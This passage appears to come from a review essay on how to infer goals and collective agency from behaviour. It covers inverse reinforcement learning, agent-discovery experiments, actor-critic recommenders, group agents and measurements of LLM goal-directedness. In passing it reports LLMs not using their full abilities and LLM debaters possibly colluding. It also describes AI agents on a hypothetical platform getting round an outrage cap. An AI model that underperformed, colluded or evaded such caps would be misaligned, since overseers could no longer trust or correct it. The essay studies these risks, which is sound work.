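| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easy goal gives less evidence, since more policies would achieve it by accident. The scores for the actual reward therefore fall as the goal gets easier, apart from a small rise at the end. The scores for the best utility function stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares describes it better than the actual reward does. In the first row, the search found a function that scored lower than the actual reward, which suggests that it missed the best one.

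### Many goals, one behaviour

The last experiment is an instance of a general problem. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of working out a system's rewards from its behaviour, and researchers have known since Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's work in 2000 that the answer is not unique. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their central theorem. A policy π is optimal for the rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

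(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^−1 R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward in each state, P_a gives the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after action a, P_π gives the same probabilities under the observed policy, I is the identity matrix, and γ sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones. The inequalities mean that the agent cannot gain in any state by choosing another action once and then returning to its policy. A whole region of possible rewards satisfies them, always including R = 0.

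Amin and Singh distinguish three reasons for the ambiguity:

- An agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any behaviour, so it might do anything, including what we observed.
- Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes nothing. The rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 describe the same preferences.
- Two different sets of preferences may recommend the same actions in the environment where we happened to watch.

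No experiment can remove the ambiguity of constant or rescaled rewards, but rescaling only changes the units. The serious difficulty is that different rewards can happen to produce the same behaviour in one environment, and experiments in other environments can resolve this. Amin and Singh prove that if the investigator can make actions lead to any outcomes, a small number of environments, growing only logarithmically, is enough to recover the rewards as fully as possible. If the investigator is limited to a fixed set of environments, choosing the most informative one each time does nearly as well as the best plan.

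On the invented platform, the test with calm videos creates a second environment, in which an algorithm that maximises anger would behave differently from one that maximises watch time. Amin and Singh's result formally justifies this test, on the assumption that the agent acts optimally in every environment and keeps the same rewards throughout. An algorithm that engineers retrain during the experiment may not meet these conditions.

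Allowing for mistakes does not remove the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers agents that, like the mouse, choose better options more often but not always. If two reward functions give such an agent the same policy, even unlimited data on its behaviour can't tell them apart. This is often harmless because all the remaining candidates would lead to the same result in the application at hand. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) recommends describing the remaining ambiguity, whereas other researchers add assumptions until only one answer is left. That is good advice for anyone investigating a platform, who could report that the evidence fits watch time or outrage as the goal but excludes advertising income.

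Even an observer who knows the goal may be unable to predict what the system will do in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses whichever of two treatments, A or B, it expects to have the better average outcome. It has learned exactly how both treatments affect its usual patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that the AI might have learned. The models make the same predictions about everything observable in the usual patients, but they differ about the new ones. One gives A a success rate of 20 per cent and B 80 per cent, so the AI would choose B. The other gives A 80 per cent and B 40 per cent, so it would choose A. An observer could not tell from the AI's past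 choices which model it had learned.

They also prove when an observer can do better. The observer can use the AI's past behaviour to compute limits on how strongly it could prefer one decision to another, and these limits sometimes rule out a decision. This is more likely the more common the new condition was in the old data.

### Replies to four objections

MacDermott and colleagues discuss most of the objections to their measure. One is that the measure could be trivial, since for any behaviour one can invent a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. They reply that the observer can define utility over variables that exclude the system's own actions. The mouse's utility would then depend on whether it reaches the cheese, not on how it moves. Another remedy is to penalise complicated utility functions.

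The MEG score depends heavily on which variables the observer picks. A policy without any randomness can get the maximum score for its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system really steers, the score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change depending on whether an outcome is divided into two values or twenty. The authors respond that MEG measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goals. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a system has a goal than a low score is that it has none.

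A policy that minimises a utility can score as high as one that maximises it, because β can be negative. A moderation team that reliably removed outrage could thus get the same score for outrage as an agent that reliably spread it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident. Researchers who want to separate the two cases can give a minus sign to policies that do worse than random ones, which is clearly necessary for a claim about what a platform is steering towards.

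The most practical objection is that recordings of the system are not enough. To work out how a system would behave if it pursued a goal but otherwise acted as randomly as possible, the investigator must know what would have happened if the real system had acted differently, and so must be able to run other policies in the same environment. The authors concede this, but point out that their algorithms need only the ability to try policies and record the results, not an explicit causal model. They also concede that the computation may be too large for complex settings, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different parts of the environment. Interventions, which Zachary Kenton and colleagues use to identify agents, might help to separate true goals from ones that fit the behaviour only in familiar conditions.

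### Is a goal a fact about the system or about the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument concerns *granularity*, or how finely we describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or to secure it for later. We could add conditions forever, and it is hard to say in general how to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition.

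Their other main argument uses the example of two mice that can each smell the cheese and observe what the other does, and that move at the same time. If they compete, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The causal diagram then contains a loop, but MEG requires a diagram without loops. Game theory has methods for solving such problems, but they assume particular kinds of strategy, and the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

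Both arguments rest on real difficulties, but neither establishes the conclusion. We can test "any cheese" against "something yellow" by offering the mouse yellow wax. If no possible test would separate two descriptions, they make the same predictions and the choice between them doesn't matter. With the two mice, an investigator can hold one mouse's policy fixed, treat it as part of the environment, and score the other. This breaks the loop, but the result holds only while the first mouse doesn't adapt. That is a serious limitation on a platform where users, agents and algorithms all adapt to one another, and it is a reason to look for models that treat the participants together.

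A theorem raises a more radical doubt about inferring goals from behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only a system's inputs and outputs. They prove that any behaviour without randomness is the *uniquely* best way to achieve some goal in some environment. That environment is the one the system "believes" it is in, and it may be nothing like the real one.

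For any deterministic policy, even a lectern's policy of doing nothing, we can imagine an environment that rewards following it exactly. Each step brings success with probability 3/4 as long as the system has followed the policy, and any deviation makes later success impossible. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. One that deviates at the first step gets only one chance, which it misses with probability 1/4. So if we may ascribe any goals and beliefs we like, the lectern is a perfectly rational agent. McGregor and colleagues say that this calls into question whether agents and non-agents can be distinguished in principle, as Orseau and colleagues try to do.

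Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* gives the best answer. On his account, a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anybody has found that description. The description may contain errors, as long as it is still shorter than the list with corrections added.

The mouse's score can be read in this way. Suppose we watch it make 1,000 moves and know where the cheese was each time. A plain list of the moves, left or right, takes 1,000 bits. If we first state that the mouse goes for the cheese four times in five, an efficient code can list the moves in about 722 bits. The saving of 278 bits is the mouse's 0.19 nats per move, converted to bits and added up over the 1,000 moves, and stating the goal takes far fewer bits than that. The goal that McGregor and colleagues construct is as empty as the one ascribed to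 Dennett's lectern. It saves nothing, because its definition has to contain all the behaviour it is meant to explain.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo come close to accepting this in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025). They write that their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They doubt that it would often be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does. Their theorem therefore refutes the view that agents differ from other systems in having some goal that fits their behaviour, but Dennett never held that view.

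Some choices are left to the observer. Dennett allows that two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that both may be real. The observer also decides which variables to describe and which rival explanations to consider. But once those choices are made, whether the goal gives the shorter description is a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard say that a measure of goal-directedness only indicates how well a model fits a system. That seems correct, and the fit depends on the system as much as on the model.

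### Measuring goals in language models

Since 2025 researchers have applied these ideas to large language models, which raise a further difficulty: a system may pursue a goal wholeheartedly and still fail for lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with the best it could have done with its own abilities:

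goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 centimetres, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17. If the model's towers actually average 16.5, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. To estimate what full use would achieve, researchers test each ability separately, for instance by asking the model only to estimate the height of one block from noisy measurements. They then simulate a model that does equally well at every step of the full task.

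They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully, and every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The scores are out of date because far stronger models have since replaced these. However, the models' ranking was roughly the same across the tasks, which suggests that the method measures something stable.

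The method covers only goals stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short, in which case a model that takes too few measurements may be pursuing another goal. A goal that no participant holds would not appear in any prompt, so finding one requires something more like MEG with an unknown utility function.

Other researchers look inside the model when its behaviour does not settle what its goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of this too. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Studies that examine a network's *activations*, the signals inside it while it runs, have had more success.

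Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids. They trained a smaller network to reconstruct, from the model's activations, the map the model seemed to be using. The network identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were the best moves on the reconstructed map. Many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may therefore have been errors about where things were. The figure probably overstates this, because several moves are often equally good, and some mistakes would match even a wrong map by chance. Altering the activations also did not reliably change the model's moves, so the study has not shown that the map guides them.

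The same study found a goal that nobody had set. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed the key, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from text about games that keys bring progress. An observer who assumed the model's only goal was the one in the prompt would have mispredicted these moves.

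Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) went further in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* by changing the supposed goal and observing the effect. They gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct programs to write in several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting something. They found a signal for the model's next step in 122 of its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They could translate this signal into a correct English description of the step more than 90 per cent of the time, three tokens (words or fragments of code) before the step began. When they copied the signal into an unfinished program in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same step in that language.

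Sen Sharma and colleagues' evidence suggests that the model kept rereading the instructions, compared them with what it had written so far and did what was left. It did not store the goal as it went along. A system can evidently steer towards an outcome without a lasting internal record of it, as long as it keeps consulting a record elsewhere. The researchers also report that models of this size did not reliably persist when they met unexpected obstacles. These models had goals by the researchers' definition, but they would often have failed James's Romeo test.

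## When can many participants be treated as one agent?

Maximum entropy goal-directedness measures how goal-directed one system is, assuming that its surroundings don't adapt to it. This assumption fails on a platform, where the surroundings consist largely of other participants, who adapt. An alternative is to change how the world works and see which parts of the system respond.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit qualifies, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water as well as a valve would, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

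Orseau and colleagues distinguish agents from devices using only what a system actually does, so their method could misclassify the rock as an agent. Kenton and colleagues add that when a system makes a single choice between two options, its policy is already too short for any goal to describe it more briefly. Such a system may still be an agent, and changing the consequences of its choice would show that it is.

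### Finding agents by experiment

Their example is another mouse looking for cheese, this time on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.3.

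*Object variables* describe what happens on one occasion. *Mechanism variables* describe the rules that produce it, and each object variable has one.

| Object variable | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| Choice: left or right | Policy: how the mouse chooses |
| Position: where the mouse ends up | Ice: how likely it is to slip |
| Cheese: whether it gets any | Location: how likely the cheese is to be on the right |

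The arrows between them form a small graph:

- Object variables: choice → position → cheese
- Mechanism variables: ice → policy ← location

If the cheese is moved so that it is on the right only one time in ten, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.3, so a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. It also goes left if the cheese's odds are unchanged but the ice makes it slip three times in four. Both arrows between mechanisms point to the policy from things that happen after the choice, as one would expect of an agent. The mouse can learn of a change through repeated trials. If the experimenter interferes with only one trial, only an object variable changes and the policy stays the same.

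Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding agents when nobody has said where they are:

1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, vary one of the two and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, find out whether the response is to an end or to a means. The mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so position is only a means. It still adapts to the location of the cheese, because getting cheese leads to nothing further in the graph. Check also that the mouse stops adapting altogether when its choice has no effects.
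3. Mark the arrows that pass both checks. A marked arrow runs from the mechanism of something an agent values to the mechanism of a decision. Decisions and values that marked arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The second step separates means from ends, which maximum entropy goal-directedness cannot do. An informal version of this step is to give the hypothetical video platform calm videos that hold users just as long, so that outrage no longer brings extra watch time.

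Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct graph under strong assumptions. Agents must always respond optimally, they must be aware of each change, and the experimenter must be able to impose any rule at any point. No live platform could meet all these assumptions. The awareness assumption still matters in practice, because an experiment that ends before the participants have learned of a change may miss an agent.

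A finished thermostat fails this test, as it failed Miehling and colleagues' definition, because its rule is fixed. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its designers together qualify as an agent. Similarly, the ranking algorithm's policy doesn't change between retrainings, so only the algorithm together with its training is an agent. Even in a simple case, then, we have to decide what to group together.

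### The actor and the critic

Many programs that learn from rewards have two parts. A *critic* predicts how much reward each action would bring, and an *actor* takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Engineers train the critic to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward.

Suppose the platform's ranking algorithm works like this, with a reward of 1 if the user starts another video and 0 otherwise. An angry video grips the user with probability 0.8 and a calm one with probability 0.2. A gripped user starts another video with probability 0.6 and a bored one with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5 for the angry video and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the calm one, so the actor shows the angry one.

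The actor and critic together maximise the reward, although neither does so on its own. The actor maximises the critic's prediction, and would do so even if the prediction were wrong. The critic minimises its prediction error, which it can do equally well by correctly predicting a low reward or a high one. If users' tastes change so that calm videos grip them with probability 0.8 and angry ones with probability 0.2, the pair adapts, because the critic's predictions swap and the actor then shows calm videos.

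Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies two agents here, the critic and the actor. The critic's policy responds to how videos affect users, and the actor's policy responds to the critic's policy. If the critic is held fixed, the actor's policy doesn't respond to users.

Deciding which parts of a system to treat as agents had already caused problems in safety analysis. In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the use of causal diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to influence. One reasonable-looking diagram of an actor-critic system treats only the critic as an agent, and implies that the system isn't trying to influence the user's state or the reward, though in any practical sense it is trying to influence both. Kenton and colleagues replied that the correct diagram has two agents. They also drew a simpler diagram, in which a single agent chooses actions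 to maximise the reward, and called it accurate too, but they did not explain what justifies replacing two agents with one.

### Replacing two agents with one

Jan Kulveit's rule of thumb in *Hierarchical Agency* was to ask whether it makes sense to model a collective as an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) explains in three steps what "makes sense" requires.

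They define an agent by a utility function and a *rationality relation*, which lists the policies that an agent with that utility function might adopt in each set of circumstances. They mostly use *best response*, which allows only the policies with the highest expected utility, given what everyone else is doing. A part of a system is an agent if its policy is always on the list.

This definition alone would count everything as an agent, even Dennett's lectern, because every policy is a best response for something whose utility never changes. Jørgensen and colleagues call such agents trivial. A *non-trivial* agent must behave differently in at least two sets of circumstances, even when its observations are the same.

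The last step uses *causal abstraction*, in which a simpler causal model takes the place of a detailed one and still predicts the effects of interventions correctly. The investigator needs one rule for translating outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and another for translating interventions. For every intervention *y* that has a translation, the two models must agree:

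translation of (what happens in the detailed model after *y*) = what happens in the simple model after (translation of *y*)

The simple and detailed models must also agree when nobody intervenes. A group is a collective agent if a simple model passes this test and has one agent where the detailed model has several.

The simple model of the actor and critic leaves out the critic and has one agent that chooses whichever video brings the higher average reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for a system with two actions and two states, like the one above. Both models choose the same video, whatever the probability that each video grips the user and however likely a gripped or bored user is to start another. This justifies saying that the actor and critic together maximise the reward.

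The justification is limited because the actor and critic behave as one reward-maximiser when users or rewards change, but not when one of the pair is itself changed. If somebody tampers with the critic so that it always predicts 0.9 for angry videos, the actor will show them even when calm videos would bring more reward. The one-agent model has no critic, so this intervention can't be translated into that model and the test doesn't cover it. A report that a group has a goal should therefore say which interventions the one-agent model covers.

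The reward is not a group-level goal either, if we count the engineers as participants. Neither the actor nor the critic pursues the reward, but the engineers combined them to obtain it.

### Sharing a goal is not enough

Participants who all want the same thing don't necessarily form a collective agent. We restate a counterexample from Jørgensen and colleagues using two moderation teams. Each team uses either an old filter or a new one. Each team gets 2 points if both use the new filter, 1 point if both use the old one, and nothing if they use different filters.

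If both teams use the old filter, a team that switches alone reduces the score from 1 to 0. Two teams that each make a best response may therefore keep the old filter. A single agent in charge of both teams would always choose the new one. The one-agent model fails because it predicts only one outcome where the detailed model allows two.

It succeeds if each team instead expects the other to adapt to its decision. Both then choose the new filter, as a single agent would. Whether a group counts as one agent therefore depends on how its members reason as well as on what they want. Kenton and colleagues' procedure does not account for how members reason. They acknowledge that it wrongly treats a human and a robot assistant as one agent when the two share a utility function.

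A shared goal is therefore not sufficient for collective agency, and the actor and critic show that it isn't necessary either. Even if every owner of AI agents on the platform secretly wanted outrage, the owners might not act as one agent. An investigator who found their motives would still need to check whether their behaviour fitted together.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a different criterion. It represents each agent by the probabilities that agent gives to outcomes, then pools these into a single set of probabilities for the group. The group meets the criterion if pooling leaves every member at least as well off. This may suit groups that form because their members gain from them. But it would exclude the platform, the case we are worried about, because users, advertisers and the company all dislike the outrage.

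### Ruling a group agent out

Auditors would also like to show that a group is not an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind. It assumes that the simple model is a correct abstraction and that every intervention in it corresponds to one in the detailed model. If two further conditions hold, the group's joint decision is not that of a non-trivial agent:

- The members' mechanisms respond to nothing. Each member keeps the same policy whatever anyone changes elsewhere in the system.
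- The simple model preserves every difference in what the group observes. Two situations that looked different to the members must not become one situation in the simple model.

The first condition is necessary because a group of fixed policies cannot adapt. The second is necessary because lumping different situations together can make a fixed policy appear to change. Suppose the AI agents always make angry videos about 90 per cent of political stories and 10 per cent of cooking stories. In a quiet month, when a fifth of all stories are political, 26 per cent of their videos are angry (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10). Before an election, when four-fifths are political, the figure is 74 per cent. Unless the model records each story's topic, the agents will appear to have adopted a new policy.

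The result is correct but offers limited reassurance, because it excludes adaptation to new rules but not the skilful pursuit of an outcome under familiar ones. A chess program with fixed rules of play has a mechanism that responds to nothing. It would play the same way if the rules of chess changed, so on this definition it is not a non-trivial agent. Yet it still overcomes almost any obstacle its opponent creates. A group of AI agents with frozen policies could likewise satisfy both conditions and still react resourcefully to falling view counts, provided that it observes them.

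Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could eventually support *debate*, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The method fails if the debaters collude. Since debaters normally read each other's arguments, knowing that their policies are fixed would not rule out collusion.

### Five countries and a vote on pollution

Few groups will match a one-agent model exactly, so it is useful to measure how closely they do. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, from 99 in the smallest to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

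*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the world's total. The number *a* sets how much the citizen gains from local pollution, *b* how quickly that gain tails off, and *d* how much the world's pollution hurts. The numbers differ from one citizen to another. The experimenters intervened by lowering *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. They then computed the *Nash equilibrium*, the outcome in which no citizen could do better by voting differently while everyone else's vote stayed the same.

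The simple model has five agents instead of 1,000. It gives each country a utility function of the same form, *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². Setting the derivative to zero gives the country's best choice:

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*

A country should therefore pollute less when the world's total is higher. The experimenters trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 new ones. They compared its error with that of a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any intervention.

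| Voting rule | Change in error | Error of the baseline | Error with countries as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | −95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | −88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | +9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Under *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting*, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country picks the level that maximises the sum of their utilities. Adding up formulas of the form *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*² gives another formula of the same form, whose coefficients *A*, *B* and *D* are the sums of the citizens' *a*'s, *b*'s and *d*'s. The country is therefore exactly the kind of agent the simple model assumes. The small remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect translation.

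Under *median voting*, each country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. The country then acts almost like a single agent, probably because the median moves smoothly when many citizens' preferences shift a little, but no formula guarantees that it will.

Under a *random dictator*, each country picks one citizen at random and follows that person's preferences. Each draw produces a different agent, so no single utility function describes the country. The baseline's error is also nearly four times as large as under the other rules, although the interventions are of the same kind. Most of the error must therefore come from the random choice of citizen, which no model that outputs a single number could predict.

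The simulation shows that how members combine their choices can determine whether a one-agent model works. The citizens had the same kinds of preferences throughout, and only the voting rule changed. As with List and Pettit's group agents, somebody had designed the rules that made a country coherent.

This result is weaker evidence that attributing goals to countries is what makes the predictions accurate. The baseline ignores the intervention, so almost any model that took account of it would do better. A neural network trained on the same 1,000 interventions to predict pollution directly, without assuming that countries want anything, would be a harder comparison. If it predicted as well as the goal-based model, talk of what a country wants would be convenient shorthand, as the individualist maintains.

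The experimenters also assumed that the interventions would leave *D*/*B* unchanged, which they knew to be true only for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting. They chose the form of the countries' utility function in advance, copying it from the citizens'. An investigator of a video platform would have no such formula to copy. If a one-agent model with the wrong utility function failed, a model with a different one might still succeed.

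### Who is inside?

A one-agent model needs a boundary between the agent and its environment. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a *reference frame*, which consists of four commitments:

- a boundary between what is inside the agent and what is outside
- a set of causal variables by which to judge whether the system is the source of its own actions
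- a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones
- a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation

The boundary between an agent and its environment often isn't obvious. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in a person's hand may be part of the person who acts and observes, or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that engineers can treat a program's step for processing incoming data as part of the agent or as part of its environment. The choice changes the *value function*, which gives the reward an agent can expect from each situation, although the program runs exactly as before.

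The choice of variables can also change which part looks like the agent. Kenton and colleagues describe a thermometer built from a blueprint. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether the reading is correct, their procedure labels the blueprint as a decision made for the sake of correct readings. Without the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer as the decision. If the model keeps the blueprint but omits whether the reading is correct, the procedure labels the thermometer as the goal.

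A badly placed boundary can make a system appear to have a goal. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with the thought experiment of Maxwell's demon. Gas fills two chambers with a small door between them. A demon opens the door to molecules coming from the right and shuts it against those from the left, until all the gas is on the left. An observer who ignores the demon can predict the gas fairly accurately by supposing that it wants to shrink, as long as the demon keeps working. If the observer includes the demon and its memory in the system, it no longer appears to have a goal. Samengo ascribes a goal to any system that becomes more orderly, which is a much looser standard than Kenton and colleagues', but a badly placed boundary can mislead an observer under either standard. On the video platform, someone who owns several thousand AI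 agents and secretly wants outrage would play the demon's role. An investigator who left the owner outside the boundary might ascribe the owner's goal to everyone else.

Most analyses of recommender systems treat users as part of the environment, outside the system. Suppose a company caps how often its algorithm may recommend outrage videos, but users go back to spending as much time on outrage as before. Whether the system got around the cap depends on how users returned to that level and on whether they count as part of the system.

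| Inside the boundary | Outrage returns because AI agents write angrier titles | Outrage returns because users pass clips to one another |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking algorithm and its training | The environment changed | The environment changed |
| Ranking algorithm, its training and the AI agents | The system got round the cap | The environment changed |
| All of these and the users | The system got round the cap | The system got round the cap |

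If the investigator leaves users outside the system's boundary, they may find only a company's algorithm that pursues watch time in a changing world. The same events may support treating the algorithm and its users as one agent that pursues outrage if the boundary includes both. If it also includes the company, the company's cap is one of the system's own actions, and someone outside the system has to make the intervention.

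An algorithm's influence on users can still be harmful when they are treated as part of its environment, as another of Kenton and colleagues' examples shows. An earlier safety proposal was that a recommender should maximise the clicks it predicts from a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by making those opinions more extreme. But engineers usually fit such models to past clicks, which depend on how earlier recommendations changed people. How users change therefore affects the predictions and, through them, the recommender's policy. The proposal works only if the engineers obtain the predictions in some other way, as its proponents probably intended.

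Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They seem right that an investigator has to choose, but it doesn't follow that all verdicts are equally good. A passenger walking through a train has different speeds relative to the carriage and the track, and we can measure both. Abel and colleagues mention that one could prefer the frame that gives the best predictions or explanations. For a platform, that would mean stating several boundaries before the experiment and comparing how well a one-agent model predicts the results under each. Jiang responded to the problem in reinforcement learning by finding an analysis whose guarantees hold wherever one draws the boundary. A group-level goal that appeared under every reasonable boundary would be similarly convincing.

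*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a deeper objection. If a system needs an outside agent to mark it off from its surroundings, then something must mark off that agent too, and so on forever. This is a serious problem for a theory of what makes something an agent in its own right. It matters less to an investigator who wants predictions, because they can draw a line around the algorithm and the AI agents and test what follows without first explaining what makes them an agent themselves.

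### From small models to real groups

The theory's worked examples are an actor-critic system with two actions, a pair of agents with two options each, and the simulated countries. All of them describe equilibria, in which every participant has finished responding to the others. Jørgensen and colleagues note that their models don't capture how agents learn on the way to an equilibrium, or groups of learning agents whose strategies cycle. This is a considerable gap for anyone studying a platform, where engineers keep retraining the algorithm and the outrage curve is still rising.

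The theory also leaves open how close an approximate match must be. Jørgensen and colleagues think the right measure of error depends on the application, so no general threshold separates a collective agent from a crowd.

They propose to study groups of language models that share a memory or exchange messages, and to simplify large systems by treating each participant's whole trained policy as a single move in a smaller game. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an application. Language models would make good subjects because Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can overturn the models' individual preferences. Experimenters can also rewrite one model's instructions, or change what its actions lead to, and run the group again. They could fit a model that treats the group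 as one agent to the effects of some of these changes, then test whether it predicts the effects of the others better than a model without goals.

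## What do measurements of groups of AI agents show?

Jørgensen and colleagues propose testing whether a one-agent model predicts a group's behaviour. Most researchers who study groups of language models have instead measured statistical patterns among the agents or followed a habit as it spread from one agent to another.

### Synergy and redundancy

*Mutual information*, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y. Suppose we toss two fair coins and let Y be whether they match. Seeing only one coin gives us no information about Y, because the other is equally likely to match it or not. Seeing both gives us 1 bit, which fully determines Y. This is *synergy*, information about an outcome that the parts carry jointly but not separately.

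*Redundancy* is information that each of several parts carries by itself. If two witnesses correctly report the same coin toss, either report gives us the full bit and the other adds nothing. *Unique* information is information that only one part carries.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how these quantities fit together:

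I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

I(X₁; Y) = redundancy + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₂

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so researchers have to define one unknown separately. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). For the matching coins, both of these values are 0, so redundancy and unique information are 0 and synergy is 1 bit, as expected.

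The rule gives a stranger answer if Y is the full result, such as "heads, tails". Each coin then provides 1 bit about Y, and the pair provides 2. The rule sets redundancy at 1 bit, which leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, even though the coins are independent. Other rules exist, but Riedl and Rosas report that some of the requirements behind them conflict, so no rule is best for every purpose.

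### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each agent named a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see one another's guesses or know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

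Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 253. If every agent guesses 25, the total is 250, and if every agent then moves up to 26, it is 260. Identical agents would go back and forth forever. They can reach 253 only if their guesses differ, for example if three guess 26 and seven guess 25.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- The *plain* prompt explains the game and recommends guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible.
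- The *persona* prompt also gives each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The *theory-of-mind* prompt adds to the persona an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

One of the measures asks whether the group's error predicts its next error better than the separate agents do:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

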